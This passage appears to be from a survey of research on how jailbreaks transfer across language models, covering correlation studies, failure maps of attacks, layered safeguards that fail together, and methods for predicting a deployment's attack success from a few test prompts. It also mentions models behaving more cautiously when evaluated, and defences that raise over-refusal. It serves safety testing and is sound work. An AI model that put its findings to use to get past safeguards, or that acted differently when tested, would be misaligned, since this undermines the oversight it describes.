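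Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model, WildGuard, labeled the refusals. A model's score on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that WildGuard did not label as refusals. The correlation between two models' scores measures how much the same prompts tend to jailbreak both.

Raw correlations understate the agreement, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate. If a prompt truly works half the time, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the halves. From that correlation $h$ they estimated the reliability of all 20 answers, $\rho = 2h/(1+h)$. They then divided the raw correlation $r$ between models $a$ and $b$ by their combined reliability:

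$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

On the recipe Chang and colleagues studied most closely, raw correlations averaged 0.930 for models from the same run and 0.767 for models from different runs. Correcting for reliabilities of around 0.945 raises these averages to about 0.98 and 0.81. The correction also passed a check in which they trained twelve of the models a second time from the same base and with the same seed, changing only how the processors divided the work. The two versions of each model had an average correlation of 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after.

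The table shows what happens as two models have less in common.

| Measure | Same pretraining run | New run, same data | New run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of non-refusal rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Success of one model's strongest tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Prompts that break one model at least nine times in ten and do the same to the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
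| Leads of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates that reverse on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Moving to a new training run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The first drop ranged from 0.145 to 0.209 across all 25 recipes. Shared training data is therefore a poor reason to extend a flag from one model to another.

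Models that share a data recipe are more alike in how often they break than in which prompts break them. When Chang and colleagues compared the models' average break rates across all the jailbreak prompts, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the particular run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The 49% figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 12% to 70%. Still, it suggests that a poor recipe can produce several fragile models with different weak points.

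Even models with different data and different runs correlate at 0.779, because all of them tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with prompts that use the strongest attack templates. Chang and colleagues removed this common part using a subset of 1,212 prompts, each of which places one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 templates. They estimated the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, then subtracted both. This raised the advantage of sharing a run on these prompts from 0.210 to 0.525. The similarity between models from one run therefore comes largely from particular combinations of template and request that work on them.

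### Why the best attack changes while strong attacks keep working

The template with the highest success rate on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of model pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. This seems to conflict with the table, where the most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run.

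Both results hold because they measure different things. If three templates succeed 90%, 88% and 86% of the time on one model, a new run that moves each rate by a few points can easily change which one ranks first, although an attacker who tried all three would hardly notice. The study ranked 91 templates and based each rate on only 5 to 24 prompts, so small shifts and sampling noise both change the order at the top. The strongest tenth contains 322 prompts, and shifts that strengthen some of them partly offset shifts that weaken others.

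Chang and colleagues chose the strongest prompts using half of the first model's answers and measured their success on the other half, so luck does not explain the 93%. The strong prompts retain most of their advantage on a new model, but the 93% should be compared with what randomly chosen prompts would have scored on the same measure. That baseline is somewhat above 50%, since the average jailbreak prompt worked 52.8% of the time by WildGuard's labels.

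Suppose a tester searches on one instance and finds 100 prompts that work at least nine times in ten. By these figures, about 75 should be as reliable on another model from the same run, about 61 on a model from a new run with the same data, and about 59 if the data differ too. The 75 is close to the highest result this measure can give, because each prompt is scored on only 20 answers, and chance can put a prompt near the nine-in-ten threshold on either side of it. A list of strong prompts is therefore worth reusing on a model from a new run, but each prompt needs to be retested there.

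Rankings carry over less well, so a developer who can fix only the worst family should not choose it from tests on another run. Even when one template led another by more than 20 points, the order reversed in 8.9% of pairs from different runs on the same data, compared with 0.05% of pairs from the same run.

The correlation of 0.984 supports extending a flag across instances built from the same run, but the two copies of each base model were post-trained on the same examples in a different order. Customers who fine-tune a model on their own data change much more than that, and they may also add filters. Chang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues of models that branched from one pretraining run and differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text. Those models refused differently after identical post-training. Extending a flag across instances from the same run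 is therefore safest when they also share the final base model.

Outsiders often do not know which base model a product uses. The pattern of prompts that break the product could help identify it. Chang and colleagues used such patterns to match each of 75 models to the other model from its run, with no mistakes. With 50 random prompts, they found the right match 98% of the time. They have shown this only for models with the same post-training recipe, so it may fail on a heavily fine-tuned product.

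### Reruns and the judge

To test whether a shared seed explains why models from the same run agree, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and data order. The original and the two repeats correlated with one another at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for copies of one run.

The reason is that processors do not always add numbers in the same order. In a separate test, runs with identical settings already had slightly different weights after the first training step. By the end of training, the first repeat was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, made no detectable difference to which jailbreaks worked. If a developer retrains a model from scratch with the same settings, the old flags need testing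 again.

With one recipe, the drop from a shared run to a new one was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for those with 300 million and 0.171 for those with 1 billion. Replacing the safety examples with others from public sources barely changed the drop, which was 0.178 compared with 0.175 for the original examples.

The judge, WildGuard, is a bigger concern. Two nearly identical models give nearly identical answers, so WildGuard may repeat its mistakes on both and overstate how similar they are. To check this, two of the authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing WildGuard's labels. Models from the same run were still more alike under the human labels, with an uncorrected difference of 0.156, compared with 0.203 under WildGuard's. The interval around the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the human labels confirm the direction of the effect but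 leave its size uncertain.

The absolute success rates from WildGuard are much less trustworthy, because it misses many refusals. An audit lowered the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%, so almost half of the apparent successes were probably refusals. These results are suitable for comparing kinds of model pair, but not for setting a flagging threshold.

The main score also measures refusal rather than harm, and an answer that does not refuse can still be useless to an attacker. On one recipe, Chang and colleagues also used WildGuard's separate label for harmful answers, and the correlations barely changed, at 0.986 for the same run and 0.821 for different runs. This partly addresses the concern, but the label does not establish that the information in an answer is correct.

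Nobody has repeated the comparison on models the size of commercial ones. Doing so would require several full pretraining runs that differ only by chance, and Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 processor-hours for each run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The three sizes tested are too small and too close together to show whether larger models would agree more or less across runs.

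### Models with similar internal representations

Testers who work with models from several developers need another way to measure how closely the models are related. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. Their judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was, which comes closer to measuring actual damage than recording whether the model refused.

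They measured similarity on harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 ordinary instructions, they recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers. They then found the 100 other instructions whose activations lay closest. If $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs found in models $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_a\cap G_b|}{|G_a\cup G_b|}.$$

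The measure equals 1 when both models group the instructions the same way. Because the instructions are harmless, it does not depend directly on how the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues measured a jailbreak's strength as its average score over ten answers from the first model. They counted it as successful on the second model if the best of ten answers scored at least 0.5. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that a jailbreak that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first model than one that failed on the second. A probability of 0.5 means that strength on the first model does not predict success on the second.

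No pair of highly similar models had a low value, but some dissimilar pairs had high values. Screeners therefore have reason to extend a flag for a strong jailbreak to highly similar models, but low similarity is a poor reason to clear an instance, because jailbreaks may transfer anyway.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Similarity may therefore partly reflect family membership. The two studies do not conflict, because this experiment cannot separate shared weights from shared data as clearly as Chang and colleagues did.

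Angell and colleagues also tried to change the similarity between models directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep its safeguards. Similarity between Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Prompts that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, at every strength threshold they tried. New attacks built on the trained students also transferred better than attacks built on the same models before training.

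The imitated model never changed in this experiment, so the improvement on the fixed set of prompts means that the student became a better predictor of which ones would break that model. This makes the student a useful stand-in when a tester cannot send thousands of attacks to a live product. The causal claim is harder to judge because both comparisons keep only prompts that are strong on the student, and the extra refusal examples may have made the student harder to break. If so, the remaining prompts would have been more powerful and likely to work on many models, whether or not those models were similar to the student.

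Image jailbreaks can fail to transfer even between closely related models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models that accept both images and text, and found partial transfer when the attacked model was highly similar to the target. The researchers optimised images against groups of up to eight close relatives of the target, most of which differed from it in a single detail of training. Larger groups improved transfer, but no image transferred to a closely related model whose training had two stages instead of one.

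A model's developer can calculate any measure based on activations, but a customer who reaches the model through a public interface usually cannot.

### Overlapping regions of failure

Researchers usually have to measure overlap between commercial models from the models' answers alone. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) does this by mapping where attacks succeed on a 25-by-25 grid. One axis records how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other records how much authority the speaker claims. An automated search rewrites prompts, places each new one in a cell, and keeps the prompt in each cell that draws the most harmful answer.

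Munshi and colleagues ran a smaller search of 3,000 queries on five models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. They counted how many of the five were successfully attacked in each cell.

| Models successfully attacked in a cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 64 | 43 | 28 | 30 | 28 |

These counts add up to 193 cells. The paper also reports 296 cells in which no attack succeeded against any model, which brings the total to 489. The grid has 625 cells, and the paper does not explain the missing 136.

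The counts in the table are probably sound. They imply 494 successes across the five models, close to the 525 obtained by adding the paper's average number of successful cells for each model. The 296 may therefore be the number of cells the search never reached, with the other 136 reached but never successfully exploited. That would make the total correct, but it is a guess, so it is better not to cite any percentage of the whole grid until the authors clarify the figure.

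If the table is accurate, all five models failed in 28 of the 193 cells (15%), and exactly one model failed in 64 (33%). If each model's failures were scattered independently over the grid, the expected number of cells common to all five would be well below one. The overlap is not random, but it is weak evidence of a common flaw because the same automated scorer assigned prompts to cells in every search. A scorer biased towards certain values would put prompts in the same cells for every model. The 12 most severe common cells occupy only five of the 25 positions on each axis, which fits this explanation.

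A cell is also much broader than a jailbreak. Two models can fail in the same cell on different prompts about different harms, so the overlap does not show that any single prompt transfers. At most, it suggests which styles of prompt are worth trying on a new model.

Munshi and colleagues also compared the sets of cells stored for each pair of models, dividing the number of cells in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. It was highest for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies. The three Claude models overlapped with each other by 0.48 to 0.55, no more than they overlapped with the other two. In this data, sharing a developer therefore did not predict shared failures. However, the sets include every cell the search filled, harmful or not, and the searches filled less than 30% of the grid on average, so the measure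 may mostly reflect where the search went.

A longer search of 15,000 queries on three other models suggests that no region should be treated as unsafe for every model. Attacks succeeded in 370 of the 394 cells that the search filled on Llama 3 8B, but in none on GPT-5-Mini, even though the search filled 72% of that model's grid. Flagging prompts by style alone would therefore have produced only false alarms on GPT-5-Mini, despite being right for nearly all the filled cells on Llama 3 8B.

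### Do different defences fail together?

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more trust in classifiers outside the model, which they can update separately. That helps against a shared vulnerability only if the added defences stop attacks that already get through. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested this with seven safeguards around one model:

- a filter that blocks improbable text and another that looks for unusual tokens;
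- a guard model with 8 billion parameters;
- two probes that read the protected model's activations, at different layers;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a method that alters the prompt in several ways and takes a vote over the answers.

In the main experiment, the researchers tested safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model that refuses relatively few requests. They used an automated search to attack each safeguard separately on 100 harmful behaviours, and repeated the whole process three times.

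As the discussion of related instances explained, no pair of safeguards agreed measurably more than two repeated attacks on the undefended model did, and 71% of the association came from how easily each behaviour could be elicited. Adjusting for this reduced the average correlation between two safeguards' failures from 0.585 to 0.171, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything. The researchers also fitted a statistical model in which each behaviour has its own difficulty and each safeguard its own strength. It predicts that the correlation would be 0.487, or 83% of the observed value, if difficulty were the only thing the safeguards had in common. The first method may give a lower share because three attacks per behaviour measure difficulty only coarsely.

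Both percentages vary with the model and the attack. On Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more readily, difficulty explained 34% of the association. With a second kind of attack on Vicuna, it explained 48%. In each case, part of what looks like a blind spot shared by two defences is a weakness in the model behind them.

The cause of a shared vulnerability matters a great deal to whoever chooses the remedy, though not to an attacker, who can exploit every affected instance either way. If several products with different filters produce the same forbidden content, the tester should first run the attack on the model without filters. If it works just as easily there, another filter of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the developer may do better to retrain the model on that behaviour.

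In the first test, the attacker could prepare a different prompt for each safeguard. In the second, the researchers sent the same 800 attack prompts to all seven safeguards. Two of them, the filter for improbable text and the early probe, blocked none of the prompts and passed on the model's own answers. Their failures therefore had a correlation of 1, both with each other and with those of the undefended model. A tester who leaves out the undefended model cannot tell whether two defences that fail together share a blind spot or do nothing.

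A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama 2, the second probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its record of failures still correlated at 0.965 with the undefended model's.

Testing the defences one at a time also made the combination look better than it was. Leaving out the guard model, the six remaining safeguards had all failed individually on 47% of behaviours, so attacks on the six together were predicted to succeed on 47%. When the researchers ran those attacks, they succeeded on 57%. On Llama 2, the predicted rate was 1.3% and the actual rate was 6.3%. An operator therefore cannot clear a layered product of a flagged family by combining test results for its parts.

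Munshi and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence by putting three defences in turn in front of the same model, Llama 3 8B, and repeating the search for attacks. Of the cells where attacks had succeeded on the undefended model, attacks still succeeded in 76.5% behind a filter for improbable text, 70.0% behind a paraphraser, and 27.3% behind a model that rewrote prompts according to safety principles. These figures probably understate how much weakness remained, since some cells dropped out only because the new search never filled them. Products built on the same weights can evidently keep much of the same weakness behind different filters, though how much depends on the filter.

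*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also has some direct evidence on the opposite arrangement, in which the same filter sits in front of different models. For each of three kinds of attack, each of the two text filters and the guard model blocked exactly the same share of prompts on Vicuna as on Llama 2. On both models, the filter for improbable text stopped every prompt with a string of optimised characters and none of the fluent prompts.

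Behind the same filter, fluent attacks succeeded 72% of the time on Vicuna and 18% on Llama 2. Both rates were almost the same as with no filter. A tester who finds a way past a widely used filter can reasonably flag the filter everywhere it runs, but has to test each underlying model to learn how much harm the bypass allows. Both models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, and the study included no commercial systems.

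## Experiments on predicting which deployments are vulnerable from a few test prompts

Deployments that share weights or a filter may share a weakness, but a tester still has to measure how vulnerable each one is. Helm and colleagues used 2,622 prompts to fully test one deployment. Their main experiment on defences took about 1.5 million calls and cost roughly $1,000, and at that rate one full test costs less than $2. For a developer with 10,000 customer configurations, testing them all would take 26 million calls and cost about $17,000, and the developer would have to repeat the tests whenever the weights or filters change. More expensive models, several tries per prompt and attacks that search for a working wording would each multiply the cost.

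Helm and colleagues instead propose sending a new deployment only a few prompts, finding the already tested models that answer most like it, and predicting its attack success rate from theirs.

### From answers to a map

An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the tester samples several responses to one prompt, the method averages their lists. Let $\mu_{ij}$ be the result for model $i$ on prompt $j$. With $m$ prompts, the distance between models $i$ and $i'$ is

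$$D_{ii'}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\mu_{ij}-\mu_{i'j}\rVert^2}.$$

This is the typical gap between the two models' answers to the same prompt. Calculating it does not require anyone to judge whether an answer is harmful.

Suppose a tester sends two prompts and the embedding has only two numbers per response. All figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Answer to prompt 1 | Answer to prompt 2 | Distance from new model | Known success rate |
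|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | – | – |
| A | (1, 3) | (3, 2) | 1 | 60% |
| B | (3, 2) | (3, 3) | 2 | 50% |
| C | (4, 6) | (6, 5) | 5 | 10% |

On both prompts, the second number in Model A's answer differs from the new model's by 1. The squared gaps add up to 2, so the distance is the square root of 2/2, which is 1. A and B are the nearest neighbours, so the predicted rate for the new model is the average of their rates, 55%.

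Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more per response, so Helm and colleagues first compress the distances into a map with eight coordinates per model. They use classical multidimensional scaling, which starts from

$$B=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,J D^{\circ 2} J,\qquad J=I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $D^{\circ 2}$ contains the squared distances among all $n$ models and $J$ subtracts the row and column averages. The coordinates are the eigenvectors of $B$ with the eight largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Distances on the map then approximate the original ones as closely as eight coordinates allow. The new model takes part in building the map, and a regression on the tested models converts its position into a predicted success rate.

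The few answers from the new model also provide a direct estimate, which is simply the share that a judge scores as successful attacks. If $\bar y$ is this share and $h$ is the prediction from the map, the combined estimate is

$$\alpha\,\bar y+(1-\alpha)\,h.$$

If the new model in the table refused both prompts, direct sampling would put its success rate at 0%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the combined estimate would be 44%. Helm and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by testing values on models whose rates they know.

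### Accuracy on 79 models

For the main test, Helm and colleagues collected one answer to each prompt from 82 models by 24 providers, with no system prompt. The prompts come from MultiBreak, a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, and cover eleven categories of harm plus 254 harmless requests in a similar style. Three models had too many failed calls, which left 79 for prediction. In each of 200 random splits, 50 models served as references and the other 29 were treated as new deployments.

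The task was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. A screener would rank the new models by predicted success rate and flag them from the top down. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to the most vulnerable quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the screener flags. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the trade-off between them. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25.

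Under the keyword judge, the combined estimate reached 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50. Using 50 prompts is a 98% reduction from a full test, but the map contributed little at that point. Adding the map to direct sampling reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by 5.2 percentage points at 5 prompts, 2.4 at 10 and only 0.3 at 50. The average weight on direct sampling rose from 17% with one prompt to 84% with 50. A tester who can run 50 random prompts could therefore count successes without using the map and get almost the same result.

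The map helps most with five prompts or fewer. If a model's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from five prompts has a standard error of 22 points, compared with 7 points for 50 prompts. At five prompts, the map alone scored 0.67 on the detection task and direct sampling scored 0.59. With the language-model judge, the scores were 0.66 and 0.60.

Another method uses no test prompts and predicts that each new model's success rate will be the average for the same provider's other models, or the overall average if there are none. The combined estimate needed only one prompt to have a smaller error than this method under the keyword judge, and did so under both judges by five prompts.

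Random splits probably make the map look more accurate than it is, because they often leave models closely related to the new one among the references. For example, the 82 models include three versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, a companion paper on general benchmarks, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) made the test harder by removing the new model's whole family from the references. The table gives their average errors, in percentage points, on medical exam questions and mathematics problems.

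| Method | Medicine, 4 prompts | Medicine, 64 prompts | Mathematics, 4 prompts | Mathematics, 64 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the reference models | 13.1 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Direct sampling | 17.7 | 4.3 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| Rasch model | 15.5 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Map alone | 9.7 | 3.9 | 10.5 | 7.0 |

The map still gives the smallest error with four prompts, even without data on models from the same family, but by 64 prompts it no longer has the smallest error on mathematics. Nobody has published the same family-level test for jailbreaks, so the map's accuracy at predicting them in an unfamiliar kind of model is unknown.

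The companion paper also proves that predicting from the nearest neighbour beats direct sampling when there are enough reference models. The proof assumes that models close together on the map have similar scores and that a large enough collection will contain a close neighbour for any new model. It also relies on an error bound from *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025), which requires the number of responses per prompt to grow faster than the cube of the number of models (the cube is about 493,000 for 79 models).

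The jailbreak experiments used one response per prompt. One is enough when a model always gives the same answer, but Helm and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, at which answers vary. According to the paper on error bounds, the large-sample conditions are unrealistic because of the cost. The measured accuracy therefore supports the method much better than the theorem does.

### Treating prompts as exam questions

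The Rasch model in the table comes from item response theory, the statistics of educational testing. It treats each language model as a candidate and each prompt as a question with its own difficulty. In the more general two-parameter version, the probability that a model with safety level $\theta$ responds safely to prompt $j$ is

$$P_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}},$$

where $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The Rasch model gives every prompt the same $a_j$. If $a_j = 1$, a model with $\theta = 1$ responds safely 73% of the time to a prompt of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time to one of difficulty 2. Direct sampling ignores this difference, so a model that happens to draw several hard prompts looks worse than it is. The Rasch model corrects for the draw.

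In the jailbreak experiment, the Rasch model was more accurate than the map alone with 10 or more prompts. The Rasch model uses the answers' scores while the map uses their wording, and the two work better together. At five prompts, a combination of the map, the Rasch model and direct sampling had an average error of 10.8 points under the keyword judge, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. This combination had the lowest error at every budget among the methods that send prompts.

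The comparison may understate what item response theory can do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and rejected the assumption of equal $a_j$ on all eight. A tester who knows how $a_j$ differs between prompts can choose better ones. The information that a prompt provides about a model is $a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$, so with equal $a_j$, a prompt that the model handles safely half the time provides about 25 times as much as one that it handles safely 99% of the time. Adaptive testing repeatedly picks the most informative prompt and updates the estimate of $\theta$.

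On three of the eight benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen prompts gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found a much larger reduction in the number of prompts needed on one benchmark, where six of the 5,694 prompts ranked ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full set (rank correlation 0.91). On HarmBench, random prompts worked just as well.

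Both papers discard prompts on which all the models behave alike, since these prompts cannot help rank the models. A jailbreak that works on every model is therefore among the first prompts removed, so a shortened benchmark can miss shared vulnerabilities. A tester who uses one to rank deployments also needs a separate list of attacks known to work widely, and should try those attacks on every deployment tested.

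Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that one underlying trait explained only 47% of the differences between models across the benchmarks, while three traits explained 77%. They call one of the three "refusal strictness". Models that scored higher on two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

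The map may also largely measure refusal strictness. When Helm and colleagues built maps from one category of prompts at a time, the harmless prompts predicted success rates about as well as the median category of harmful ones. They read this as evidence of a general behavioural posture. Testers could therefore profile a product without sending it any harmful requests. But the result also suggests that the map mostly identifies generally permissive models, and may be much worse at detecting a model that is strict except for a single gap.

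### One model under 100 system prompts

Helm and colleagues' second population was the 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They had another model write system prompts for these versions that resemble those of real deployments. Some prompts contained explicit safety rules, while others set a persona, a tone, an output format or a specialist field. The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the versions.

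Although all 100 configurations have identical weights, a rate measured on one is a poor estimate of the rate on another. Chang and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between models from the same pretraining run, but they did not vary the system prompt, so the two results do not conflict. Shared weights are still a good reason to test every deployment of a model for a known jailbreak, but they do not justify assuming that all deployments are equally vulnerable, or that the rest are safe because one did well.

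Some of the range may come from the keyword judge, which may miss refusals that the model words differently because the system prompt sets a persona or an output format. The paper reports only overall rates for these configurations, so readers cannot tell whether a stricter system prompt weakens every kind of attack or stops some kinds completely.

However, independent work supports the main finding. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with three attacks, keeping each attack fixed while changing the system prompt. Ordinary system prompts written without safety in mind could greatly change the success rate. These changes correlated with differences in the models' internal activations along an axis related to refusal, and a prompt's position on that axis strongly predicted whether the attack would work.

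Finding the most vulnerable quarter was harder among the system prompts than among the 79 models. With 10 test prompts, the combined estimate scored 0.73 on the system prompts and 0.84 on the models. With 50, it scored 0.86 and 0.94. With only 5, it scored 0.62 on the system prompts. An operator with many configurations of one model should therefore plan to use more than 10 test prompts on each.

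### Moving a defence to similar models

If models that answer alike are also weak in similar ways, a defence tuned on one of them might protect the others. Helm and colleagues tested this with a simple defence that places one example of an attack and a refusal before the user's prompt. They took 220 candidate examples from refusals by models with low attack success rates. For each of 23 development models, they tested every candidate on 99 attacks and kept the one that worked best. This took 21,780 calls per model, so reusing the result on similar models could save many calls.

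A further experiment compared ways of choosing which model's defence to give to another model. On 30 models that had a development model from the same provider, the defence from the nearest development model on the map reduced the success rate by 32.7 points under the keyword judge, compared with 28.6 points for the defence from a random development model by the same provider. Under the language-model judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, a difference too small to matter much in practice.

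The advantage also depends on how many coordinates the map has. For each judge, Helm and colleagues chose the version of the map that worked best on other models. With the eight coordinates they used for prediction, the advantage over the same provider's defence was 2.0 points under one judge and 0.7 under the other, and neither advantage was statistically significant.

Three development models, chosen to represent the whole map, achieved 93% of the reduction from all 23 under the keyword judge and 99% under the language-model judge, though this result comes from only 15 target models. Three were enough partly because 67 of the 82 models fall into one large cluster. The defences were also less model-specific than the matching suggests. Giving all 15 targets the single best example would have reduced the success rate by 28.2 points, slightly more than the 27.6 points from matching each target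 to its nearest development model. Here, the map was useful for finding a good example without trying every candidate on every target.

With the defences, the development models answered far fewer harmless prompts. On a set of 100, the share answered fell from 73% to 41% under the keyword judge and from 68% to 47% under the language-model judge. Helm and colleagues also tested the defences on attacks that they had not used to choose them. Across eleven models, the increase in refusals of harmless prompts roughly offset the reduction in successful attacks, with a net gain of 2 points under one judge and a net loss of 2 points under the other.

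By this measure, the examples made the models refuse more requests of every kind without helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits the trade-off Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured across benchmarks. Over-refusal did not differ detectably whether the defence came from the nearest model, a model from the same provider or a random model, so better matching would not have fixed it. The experiment tested only this kind of defence, and a filter or further training might do better.

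### Using the map as a screen

"The most vulnerable quarter" is a relative label. It would apply to a quarter of deployments even if all of them had success rates below 3%, and three quarters would go unflagged even if all the rates were above 60%. The label is useful to an operator deciding where to spend a fixed testing budget. To decide whether a deployment is safe enough, the operator needs a threshold for the predicted rate itself, such as those discussed under the rules for deciding that a vulnerability is shared.

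Whether a model passes an absolute threshold depends on the judge. The two judges ranked the models similarly, but the average attack success rate was 51.3% under the keyword judge and 22.6% under the other, so a 30% threshold would flag the average model only under the keyword judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a wider gap for attacks in languages with little training data, which succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time by a stricter model judge. The rates in the map experiment may also be too high for another reason. Helm and colleagues compute them over all 2,622 prompts, apparently including the 254 harmless ones, and answering all of those would add 9.7 percentage points to a model's rate without a single jailbreak.

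An average can also hide one severe weakness. Drug manufacturing accounts for 88 of the 2,622 prompts. A deployment that complied with all 88 and refused everything else would have a success rate of 3.4% and rank among the safest. A random sample of ten prompts would include none about drug manufacturing 71% of the time, and a sample of 50 would include none 18% of the time.

The categories in this experiment are also kinds of harm, while screening for shared vulnerabilities concerns jailbreak techniques. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran an automated attack with three templates against two small open models and found that different templates broke different prompts. Against one model, its role-play template succeeded on 19% of prompts after one round of refinement and on 53% after three. A low average from one style of attack is therefore weak evidence about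 how well other styles would work.

Instead of predicting an overall average, a tester could record how often one jailbreak family works on each reference model and use the map to predict that rate for new deployments. Doing this for every family would show which weaknesses the deployments are likely to share. Helm and colleagues came closest when they predicted the rate for each category of harm, but they did not test prediction by jailbreak technique. If the map mainly reflects how strictly models refuse requests, its predictions might be poor for techniques that disguise the request.

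The map predicts a deployment's vulnerability by averaging the rates of neighbouring reference models, so its prediction cannot exceed the highest rate among them. Helm, Johnson and Priebe acknowledge this limit for benchmark scores. A deployment more vulnerable than every reference model will therefore look safer than it is. The reference models here range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3 Flash and include none of the leading models of autumn 2026. Several are no longer available. Operators of newer models would have to build their own reference collection and keep it up to date.

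They would also need to notice when a provider changes the model behind a product. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 40 prompts per benchmark were enough to distinguish 99.5% of pairs among 134 models on at least one benchmark. To see whether a test could detect a model that behaves better when evaluated, they instructed models to be especially cautious during the test. Checking for improbable patterns of answers caught at least 90% of cases in which models were cautious on only some prompts, but only 35% of cases in which they were cautious on every prompt. Comparing the model's safety level with an earlier measurement caught most of the rest. All of this assumes that the earlier measurement reflected the model's normal behavior, and a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

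The attacks were simpler than many real ones. Helm and colleagues sent only the last message of each MultiBreak conversation, without the earlier turns that make a harmful request seem like a natural next step. A deployment could refuse the isolated message but comply with it at the end of the full conversation. The map may still rank models correctly for multi-turn attacks, but Helm and colleagues did not test that.

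No outside group appears to have repeated the jailbreak prediction experiment. The closest follow-up, *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), has the same lead author and concerns general benchmarks. It addresses the original map's requirement that every model have answered the same prompts, which operators who pool past test results will rarely meet. In one public collection of evaluations, 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

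The extension compares answers to similar prompts as well as identical ones, and gives more weight to pairs of prompts that are closer in meaning. On a suite of 18 tasks and 93 models, it lowered the average error with one prompt per task from 17.1 to 13.7 points. With eight prompts per task, direct sampling had a lower error (9.2 points) than either the original map (11.1) or the extended one (10.9). Combining the extended map with direct sampling lowered the error to 7.3 points.

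## Testing and monitoring deployed systems

Testers can use a prediction from a few prompts to decide where to look, but somebody still has to attack the products that people use. Outside testers run fixed sets of attacks or have specialists search for new ones. Developers can also look for jailbreaks in their own traffic.

### Fixed attacks on four flagship models

The tester builds a fixed set of prompts by combining harmful requests and attack techniques chosen in advance, then sends the same set to every product through its public interface. A judge scores the replies. Because the prompts do not adapt to the replies, the test is cheap to run and products are easy to compare.

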